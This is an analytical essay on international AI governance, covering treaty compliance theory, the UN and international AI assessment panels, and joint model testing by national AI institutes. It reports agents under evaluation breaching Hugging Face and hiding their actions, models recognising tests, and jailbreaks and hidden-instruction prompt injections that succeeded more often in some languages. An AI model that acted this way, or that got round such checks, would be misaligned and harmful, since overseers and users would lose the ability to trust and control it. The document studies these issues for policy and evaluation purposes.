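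According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has largely shaped how scholars think about international institutions since the mid-1980s. On this view, an institution helps mainly by telling each party whether the others are complying. Institutions do this in very different ways. The nuclear non-proliferation regime has inspectors, while most human rights treaty bodies do not inspect. How long cheating on an AI agreement could stay hidden would therefore depend on the agreement's design, as well as on how easy the activity is to detect.

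### Do governments cheat on purpose?

Lawyers and political scientists disagree about how often governments behave like the players in these games. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, thought that deliberate violations were rare. They believed nobody could measure the general level of compliance, so they adopted the working assumption that governments tend to comply. They reasoned that governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, and that officials then follow the rules routinely because reopening every decision takes time and staff.

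"On Compliance", a 1993 paper by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, attributes most apparent breaches of treaties to unclear wording, lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy or society. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controlled. Most of the rest were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help.

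Capacity is a particular problem when a treaty tries to change what private companies do. A government can stop its own atmospheric nuclear tests by deciding to, but to reduce emissions from power stations it needs laws, technical staff and a regulator that companies obey. A treaty on frontier AI would be much closer to the emissions case. A government could sincerely promise that no company would exceed an agreed compute threshold, and then fail to notice when one did.

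Unclear rules would cause trouble even between governments acting in good faith. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States from testing components of a space-based defence. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Reagan administration set up a legal unit to check each planned test against detailed internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret, so the Soviet Union could not check whether the tests met them. An AI developer's government might likewise use a classified method to decide that a training run did not count towards the threshold, and the other side would have little reason to believe it.

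Some violations were clearly deliberate. The same treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. It claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout. Chayes and Chayes argued that this showed even a security agreement could survive some violations, much as traffic police tolerate drivers slightly over the speed limit. Still, the United States had made further progress on arms control conditional on a solution, which looks much like enforcement.

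Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but thought it proved very little. They compared it to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and may comply because they promised little beyond what they would have done anyway. The paper defined the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires of a state and what the state would have done without it.

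Their model of a trade agreement shows why deeper agreements are harder to enforce. Without an agreement, each of two countries sets tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37%.

They found many shallow agreements. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, cut launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. By contrast, signatories repeatedly violated the ambitious naval treaty that the major powers signed in Washington after the First World War. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons,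 above the 33,000-ton limit, and Japan often broke the rules in secret.

Downs and colleagues conceded that the later treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and reduced strategic arsenals were deep but had no strong enforcement provisions. They suggested that political changes in the Soviet Union might explain why the cuts were acceptable. That explanation is more convincing for the strategic treaty of 1991 than for the missile treaty of 1987, which the two sides signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Downs and colleagues also admitted that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but they objected that governments know much less about how to produce such changes on purpose.

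Their argument is a reason not to rely on early success in AI agreements. Governments could easily comply with the Council of Europe's convention, because it lets them decide when testing is appropriate. Their compliance would be little evidence of whether the United States or China would delay a valuable model under a stricter agreement. Chayes and Chayes would reply that modest agreements can lead to stricter ones, as happened with the ozone treaties, but the stricter ozone rules came with trade restrictions against countries that did not join.

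Barrett thought both sides had neglected participation. A state that can legally withdraw does not need to cheat, so penalties for breaking the rules are useless if there is no penalty for leaving. He also argued that if members can credibly punish a country for staying out, they can also punish smaller breaches by members. When Russia threatened not to comply with the ozone rules, the other parties hinted that they would restrict trade, which was enough to persuade Russia to comply.

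Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, wrote that a treaty has to simultaneously get countries to join, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Negotiators can easily achieve one of these by giving up another. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded more generous credit for the carbon their land absorbed as a condition of joining. They joined, but the protocol then required less of them.

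Barrett's example of an arrangement that works is the dispute over American steel tariffs. The United States imposed the tariffs in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on products that included citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in presidential elections. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start. The threat was credible because the EU had a legal right to retaliate and a reason to do so, and the United States had too much to lose by leaving the organisation.

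An AI agreement between the United States and China would have no such trading system to support it unless they built one. Each could threaten to resume whatever it had agreed to stop, but that threat is weakest when the other side has already gained a lasting lead. A rule would be more likely to hold if violations could be detected before they brought much benefit.

From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships routinely exceeded the limits. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which officials could check in port. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. Advocates of the cooperative approach credit greater transparency, while Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator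 about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since officials could both see a missing tank before the ship discharged any oil and keep the ship in port at little cost to themselves. Requiring monitoring equipment in large data centres might have the same advantages over limiting what developers do there, provided that engineers can make equipment that reveals a forbidden training run.

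## Shared scientific assessment, and when it has led to binding rules

Governments need some common view of which dangers are serious before they can write rules about frontier AI or design equipment to detect breaches. Assessment panels try to provide one by reviewing existing research, judging how reliable it is and summarising it for governments. Many advocates of AI cooperation hope that such panels will lead to treaties, as happened with the ozone layer, but panels on other subjects have had less success.

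### From mandate to publication

A panel's mandate determines what it may study. Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate change, its effects and possible responses. There are two comparable efforts for AI. The International AI Safety Report covers the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. According to the UK government, thirty nations agreed on the report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 with a much wider mandate, to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, from health care to human rights. The Assembly excluded military uses, which may be the ones that rival governments worry about most.

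The assessments differ in how they choose their scientists. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists to the IPCC, and its elected bureau selects from the nominees. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and leads its writers, while governments nominate experts to a separate advisory panel. For the UN Panel, the Secretary-General shortlisted candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed 40 members for three years. The rules allow at most two members from any one country or employer, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*. Because Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, agreement between the two AI assessments is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had separate leaders.

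Each assessment also needs a rule for what counts as evidence. Climate scientists can rely mainly on peer-reviewed papers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that doing the same for AI would exclude the most current information, which the leading companies hold privately. Both AI assessments accept preprints and company data, which makes them somewhat less reliable.

The procedures differ most in the effort spent on review. IPCC authors write two full drafts, outside experts comment on both, governments comment on the second, and the authors must answer every comment in writing. The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors and received more than 78,000 comments. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report also organises outside review, and the chair and writers then decide which comments to use. The UN Panel had far less time for its first report. It first met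 in March 2026, and its co-chair Maria Ressa said at the launch on 1 July that the members had written the text in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. They planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards.

The last step before publication, at the IPCC, is government approval. Neither AI assessment has an equivalent.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
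|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists per cycle | More than 100 experts | 40 appointed members |
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year; first full report due in 2027 |
| Shorter publications | Special reports | Key Updates | Thematic briefs |
| Governments' part in the text | Comment on drafts, then approve the summary line by line | Nominate experts who comment | None |
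| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |

### What governments gain by approving the text

IPCC delegates and authors spend about a week reviewing the Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence, and a sentence passes only if no government still objects to it. The authors can refuse a change that the underlying chapters do not support. In Madrid in 1995, the scientists proposed calling the human influence on climate "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after a long argument the meeting settled on "discernible". In 2014, delegates removed from the summary figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, but the full report kept them.

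This interference also makes it harder for governments to dismiss the findings, because their own delegates have accepted them, but the protection is limited. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from "welcoming" the report.

People planning an AI panel disagreed about whether to copy the procedure. The Carnegie Endowment favoured several complementary assessments, including a UN one that would deeply involve member states to give its conclusions political legitimacy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council should approve reports by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, which would have stopped one or two governments from blocking a sentence.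 Governments were divided too. Oweke, who had represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a channel for states to guide the panel's administration, and that richer countries "fervently opposed" any such influence.

The richer countries largely won. Bengio defended the result at the July launch, arguing that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. The disadvantage is that no government has endorsed the UN Panel's findings, so an official who dislikes one can describe it as the opinion of 40 individuals.

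Freedom from government editing also does not guarantee a panel's independence from industry. Oweke counted four UN Panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not published the amounts, the conditions or its members' financial interests. They did not claim that anyone had captured the Panel, but they asked for individual declarations and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. This request seems modest, since the IPCC already has a committee that reviews its authors' disclosures in confidence. The UN Panel has no comparable rules because governments could not agree on detailed procedures in 2025 and left the members to write their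 own.

Most governments support the Panel, but the United States does not. The Associated Press reported that the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and that the American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China voted in favour. China and the United States each have two members on the Panel. TIME reported the same month that the United States had declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, although it had backed the first. American scientists still help to write both the Panel's assessment and the International AI Safety Report.

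### The 2026 findings

Bengio and his co-authors published the second International AI Safety Report on 3 February 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They found that capabilities were still improving quickly, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, but remained uneven. In 2025 several developers had released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out the models helping a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less informative. Twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks, most of them voluntary.

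The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reached similar conclusions about safety and also described who has the technology. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Those companies also design most of the methods for testing their models' safety, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel's members found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The uncertainties they acknowledged included how much AI raises the danger of a deliberately caused pandemic and whether existing governance measures work.

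Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different disciplines and countries had to agree on it. Tucker, Dignum and their co-authors saw this as a fault. The Panel has a mandate to record disagreement as well as consensus, and if a text states only what nearly everyone accepts, a minister cannot tell whether two members or fifteen thought the danger was greater. IPCC authors deal with this by attaching standard terms for confidence and likelihood to their findings. The UN Panel could do the same without involving governments. The critics also noticed that the report warned against relying on developers' own tests and then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

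The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September. It dealt with a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. According to the UN Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The members were more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not take uncertainty about one as evidence of safety.

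*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) rejected this reading. It argued that the agents did what their makers had set them up to do, because they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak limits on their behaviour. It also argued that the Panel should concentrate on holding companies liable. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) had made the related complaint in July that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

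The two explanations both include poor security, but they call for different laws. National courts and regulators can address much of the problem if careless companies are its only cause, but governments have more reason to seek common limits on what anyone trains or releases if ordinary training produces such behaviour even at careful companies.

A second brief, in November, covered what countries need in order to benefit from AI. The Panel concluded that they can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, and need not develop frontier models, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* also reports that users can get around a model's protections more easily in some languages with little training data than in English. A test in English may therefore miss dangers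 that people in Ethiopia or Laos would face.

The Panel's work goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same 2025 resolution created. Ambassadors from Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Guterres set out four priorities there: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD. All 193 UN members can take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) presents this breadth as the Dialogue's main appeal, given that 118 countries had no part in any influential international process on AI governance, by a UN count.

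Ressa told reporters that prescribing policy was the Dialogue's job. The Dialogue is poorly equipped for that, because it consists of two days of speeches and discussion rather than treaty negotiation. The second session takes place in New York in May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. That leaves member states one scheduled session before the deadline Guterres proposed in Bridgetown for a multilateral framework.

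### How experts might change what governments want

*Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, is the standard account of how science affects agreements. It defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and a credible claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem they work on, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

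In Haas's account, a shock or a technical problem leaves governments unsure of their interests. Officials then turn to experts, who tell them what causes the harm and which responses could work. Some take posts in ministries and international bodies, where they keep arguing for the same view after public attention has faded. If this happens in several countries at once, governments that held very different positions begin to want similar things. Haas had earlier found this pattern in the Mediterranean, where Algeria and Egypt became more supportive of pollution controls after marine scientists gained influence in their administrations.

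This would matter a great deal for AI, because the game theory of agreements usually takes each government's interests as given. If experts can change what a government thinks it stands to lose, they can turn a cheating problem into an easier one. It is hard to show that the experts caused the change, because governments may listen to scientists only when they would give up little by following the advice.

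### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, which would destroy ozone. For a decade American and European bodies published competing estimates of the damage. In early 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other agencies published a single assessment by about 150 scientists from 11 countries. Negotiators could then debate policy using the same estimates.

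Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century because the proposed mechanism was plausible and the harm could be serious. British scientists had reported the hole in 1985, but the results from research flights that pointed firmly to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing.

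Article 6 of the treaty also requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments. After the first assessments, the parties agreed in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gave much of the credit to the technology panels, where engineers from companies that used CFCs worked out what could replace the chemicals in each use. A firm that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs might learn there that a competitor had managed without them.

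A rival explanation is that the protocol cost little compared with its benefits. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites American government estimates that it would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancers, for $21 billion. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would have gained more than $1.3 trillion by doing so. The figures depend on assumptions about deaths many decades ahead, but even large errors would not close the gap. In the terms of Karp and Zhao's model, a country gained more from its own cuts than they cost, so it had hardly any reason to cheat.

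I would be wrong, though, to treat cost and science as separate explanations.

 Washington could only put a value on the avoided cancers because scientists had estimated how much ozone CFCs would destroy.

### The nuclear test ban

Seismologists were working on how to monitor a nuclear test ban before any treaty existed. In 1958 experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and six other countries agreed that about 170 monitoring posts on land and some on ships could detect and identify most underground explosions down to about five kilotons. Within months, new data from American tests suggested that the network would perform worse than the experts had estimated, but the Soviet Union refused to reopen the question. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover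 underground tests.

The disarmament conference in Geneva tried again in 1976, when it set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed. The group only had to design and try out an international exchange of seismic data, not judge whether a ban was desirable. More than 30 countries took part in each of its large trials in 1984 and 1991. The early design proved cumbersome, so the group moved to a smaller core of stations that report continuously and a larger set that supplies data on request. It began a third trial with this design in 1995.

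For much of this time the American government did not want a comprehensive ban, yet its seismologists kept working with Soviet colleagues. When formal negotiations began in 1994, diplomats already had a tested design for seismic monitoring. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations in its monitoring system.

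The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it, and several have not. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents doubted both that monitors would catch every small test and that the country could keep its weapons reliable without testing. Better seismology could address only the first doubt. The monitoring system still works, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

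### Climate

The IPCC's reports have often come shortly before treaties. Its first assessment appeared in 1990, two years before governments adopted the UN climate convention. The second, in 1995, preceded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and the fifth was completed in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement. If the test is whether a treaty follows, this record supports the claim that shared science prepares the way for treaties.

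The duties remained weak. The 1992 convention gave rich countries an aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels but did not clearly oblige them to meet it. Under the Paris Agreement each country must submit a target and report on its progress, but it chooses the target itself and breaks no legal duty by missing it. In 2021 the IPCC called human influence on warming "unequivocal". By then, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% above their 1990 level.

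Greater scientific certainty did not make cutting emissions cheaper. Sunstein's figures for the Kyoto Protocol were almost the reverse of those for ozone, with about $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits. Later estimates of climate damage are much higher, and clean energy has become far cheaper, so the figures are useful only as a guide to American thinking around 2000. But they help explain why the United States led on protecting the ozone layer and abandoned the Kyoto Protocol.

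In July, an AFP reporter compared the UN Panel to the IPCC, telling the Panel's co-chairs that the IPCC had spent years describing the science and that "it didn't work". Bengio replied that policy belonged to the Global Dialogue and that many scientists, including him, argue for particular policies outside the Panel. This division of labour is fair, but Haas's experts succeeded by bringing a policy aim into government. A panel that may not make recommendations has to rely on its members to make them elsewhere.

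### Which conditions AI meets

| | Ozone | Test ban | Climate | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree on the cause of harm? | Largely, by 1988 | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Can outsiders measure the restricted activity? | Yes, from production and trade | Yes, except very small tests | Mostly | In part |
| Who has to change? | A small number of chemical companies and their customers | Governments with nuclear weapons | Almost everyone | A few companies at first |
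| Is restraint cheap for the leading states? | Yes, once substitutes appeared | Not for all of them | No | Probably not |
| How does assessment feed into rules? | The treaty requires it | Trials supplied the monitoring design | Reports inform negotiations | Through a forum with no power to make rules |

AI most resembles the ozone case in that only a small number of organisations would have to change. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and its 1988 decision to stop making them weakened resistance everywhere. The UN Panel counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. An agreement that applied to a few companies in the United States and China would cover most frontier development, at least until others caught up.

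Unlike refrigerator makers, who could change the coolant and sell much the same refrigerator, frontier developers have no substitute that is as capable as their present models and reliably under control. Bengio said in July that developers could build AI with a much stronger focus on honest answers, though this might not be the most profitable approach. If research produced such a design with little loss of performance, Washington and Beijing would see much less to lose from restraint. Finding one may be the most useful thing safety research could do for a treaty.

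Experts on AI also fall short of being an epistemic community in Haas's sense. They share standards of evidence well enough to write joint reports, but the dispute over the Hugging Face breach shows that they do not agree on causes, let alone on policy. According to the Panel's September brief, some experts think outcomes as severe as human extinction are plausible, others think them very unlikely, and nobody has a reliable estimate. The Montreal negotiators were also uncertain, but they had a chemical mechanism and models for estimating how much ozone a given amount of CFCs would destroy. There is no comparable way to calculate the probability of disaster from an amount of compute.

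For these reasons the test ban is probably the better guide to the next few years. The seismologists needed only their governments' permission to try out methods together, whether or not those governments wanted a treaty or agreed on how dangerous testing was. The nearest equivalent is national institutes' joint testing of AI models, although this measures what a model can do and does not yet show whether a government is keeping a promise. The test ban is also a warning, because twenty years of good technical work did not persuade the most important states to ratify it.

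### Whether panels are too slow

An IPCC cycle of six or seven years would be too slow to be useful for frontier AI. Even annual reports go out of date quickly. In July the UN Panel, using figures up to May, reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for a model with access to tools. Governments also sometimes act before an assessment is ready. In June 2026, while the Panel was finishing its report, an American export-control order made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount.

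Both AI assessments use interim publications to address the objection. The International AI Safety Report issued two Key Updates in the autumn of 2025, between its annual editions. By September, the UN Panel had published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, which happened the same summer. However, Oweke notes that the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Panel released the September brief unedited, when experts were already disagreeing about the cause of the breach.

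Some findings go out of date faster than others. Benchmark scores may last only a few months. The finding that models can recognise when they are being tested appeared in both the February and July reports, and it would affect the design of any testing rule regardless of the latest scores. A treaty could use annual reports for longer-lasting findings like this one and interim briefs to signal that a threshold needs changing, much as the ozone parties used their four-yearly reviews, but on a shorter timetable.

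Even an update published within a week depends on what developers disclose, unless public bodies can examine the models themselves. Ressa said in July that developers can watch their systems behave in the real world, while everyone else gets what the companies choose to share.

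## Joint testing of AI models by national institutes

Governments set up national AI institutes partly to avoid relying on what developers chose to disclose. The institutes employ engineers who test AI models and advise officials on what they find. The UK and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, the International Network brought together institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

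After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the Network's current name and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They also said they would focus on the science of measuring what advanced AI can do. MLex reported the new name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The technical work changed less than the headline might suggest, because the members' joint tests had been about methods from the beginning.

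| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members involved | Three, with comments from others | Ten | Nine, without the United States |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two in each half of the exercise, unnamed |
| Languages | English, and 14 in one test | Ten | Nine |
| Material | Three public question sets | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts; two sets of hacking problems | 156 agent tasks per language; 119 hacking problems |

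### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone can download and run. They used public benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) that strong models already found easy, because they wanted to learn how to test together, not to discover anything new about Llama. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results.

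On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the American institute scored the model at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporean at 89.9%. All three had first shown the model eight worked examples, and two of them had used the same eight. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs differed in how they picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much text they let the model write. A model that reaches the length limit before it states its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

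No such error caused the gap on a reading test, which included some questions that the text did not answer. The British institute scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean at 77.5 and the American at 82.7. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had refined its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic ones. All three results were legitimate. The American score is closer to what the model can do for a skilled user, and the British score is closer to what it does for someone who simply asks. If a law had set a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

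### Ten languages

In the second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, the members tested whether protections that work in English also work in other languages. They asked the model for help with crimes or with breaches of privacy and copyright, or tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking). A separate AI model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and then people at the institutes marked the answers in the languages they knew.

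*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Acceptability rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, and all were within about 10–15% of the English rate. The models were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japan's run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, though, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

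The AI judge was a serious source of error. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the answer then gave harmful help. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human markers rejected 81, and the judge caught only 41 of those. It never rejected an answer they had accepted. An institute that relied on this judge would have reported about half the true failure rate for that set.

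People also disagreed with each other. When two very similar answers described how someone might disable copyright protection, the French marker thought there was enough detail to act on and the English marker did not. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there. Clearer marking instructions would help with the first problem, but the second comes from a difference between countries' laws, which a common method should probably allow for.

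The UK led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. Its team gave the model ten attempts at each problem, which produced 800 results on one benchmark and 130,000 on another that France had built. This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance and used Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK institute. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) concludes that these steps saved much of the time members would otherwise have spent reconciling results.

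### Agents

The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore gave two models simulated tools, such as a file reader or a payment service, and set them tasks in nine languages. In some tasks, the user openly asked for help with fraud. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data. A third group of tasks was harmless but vague, so a careful agent would stop and ask for clarification. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%.

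These figures are worse than those for ordinary conversation, but they do not separate unsafe behavior from incompetence. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool wrongly. The Canadian team found the reverse problem in Farsi, where agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it because they struggled with the translated tools. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it. France's team concluded that a single pass rate over such different tasks was extremely hard to interpret, which seems right.

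Translation also changed the tests. Kenya had written ten fraud tasks, some of which mentioned the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa. Singapore's Hindi version used Airtel Money instead, because Indian users would recognise it. This made the Hindi task more realistic but not quite the same as the original. The AI judges disagreed with people more than before, on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

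The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. The European Commission described the work as contributing technical expertise to the Network (*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). All three testers started from the same set-up and changed one thing at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped.

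Repeating the tests mattered a good deal. On one benchmark of 79 problems, each attempted ten times, one model solved 45 problems on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 39. The result of a single attempt at any of those problems would have depended on luck as much as ability. Each extra attempt up to about the fifth made the teams more certain of the average, but further attempts helped little.

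The published account of this exercise contains an error that shows why outside checking is useful. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed analysis, higher temperatures made Model E perform worse and hardly affected Model F. The list of key findings and the UK institute's summary reverse the two models. Anyone who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model, and because the models are anonymous, outsiders cannot easily rerun the test to find out which version is correct.

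### What a common method fixes

The members have since turned from exercises to written guidance. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which UK AISI set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July the Network, whose new name is abbreviated NAAIMES, finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

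The document addresses the disagreement over the reading test. Evaluators should always mark answers by the same criteria, but they should use the same prompt for every model only when they want to find out how well that prompt works. To find out what each model can do, they should tune the prompt to the model, because a prompt that suits one model may hide the abilities of another.

An evaluator who keeps tuning the prompt on the same questions will end up with an inflated score. The document therefore recommends tuning on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and reporting results only from the rest. Evaluators should also run several trials, check AI judges against human markers, and keep complete records of the model's output. They should record which company hosted the model, because some hosts run compressed versions that perform worse.

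This would prevent most accidental differences between laboratories, but it would not show that a test predicts real-world harm. It also would not stop models from recognising that they are being tested, and the document warns that evaluators cannot rule this out just because a model never mentions being tested.

The document does not cover agents, deliberate attempts to break a model's protections, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they could not do otherwise. Governments worried about biological weapons or loss of control need these kinds of evidence. The document also does not cover how to interpret results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

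### Who runs the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote tasks, translated and marked answers, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three exercises. The same is true of Canada, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern.

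Adan and her co-authors argued that taking part in a test does not enable a country to run its own, and recommended that every participant get direct access to the models and lead some part of the work. They acknowledged that they could not tell from the records whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Dividing the work this way is cheaper than having ten institutes run everything, but a government without the equipment or staff to repeat a test has to trust another government's result. Adan and her co-authors found no published exercise after July 2025.

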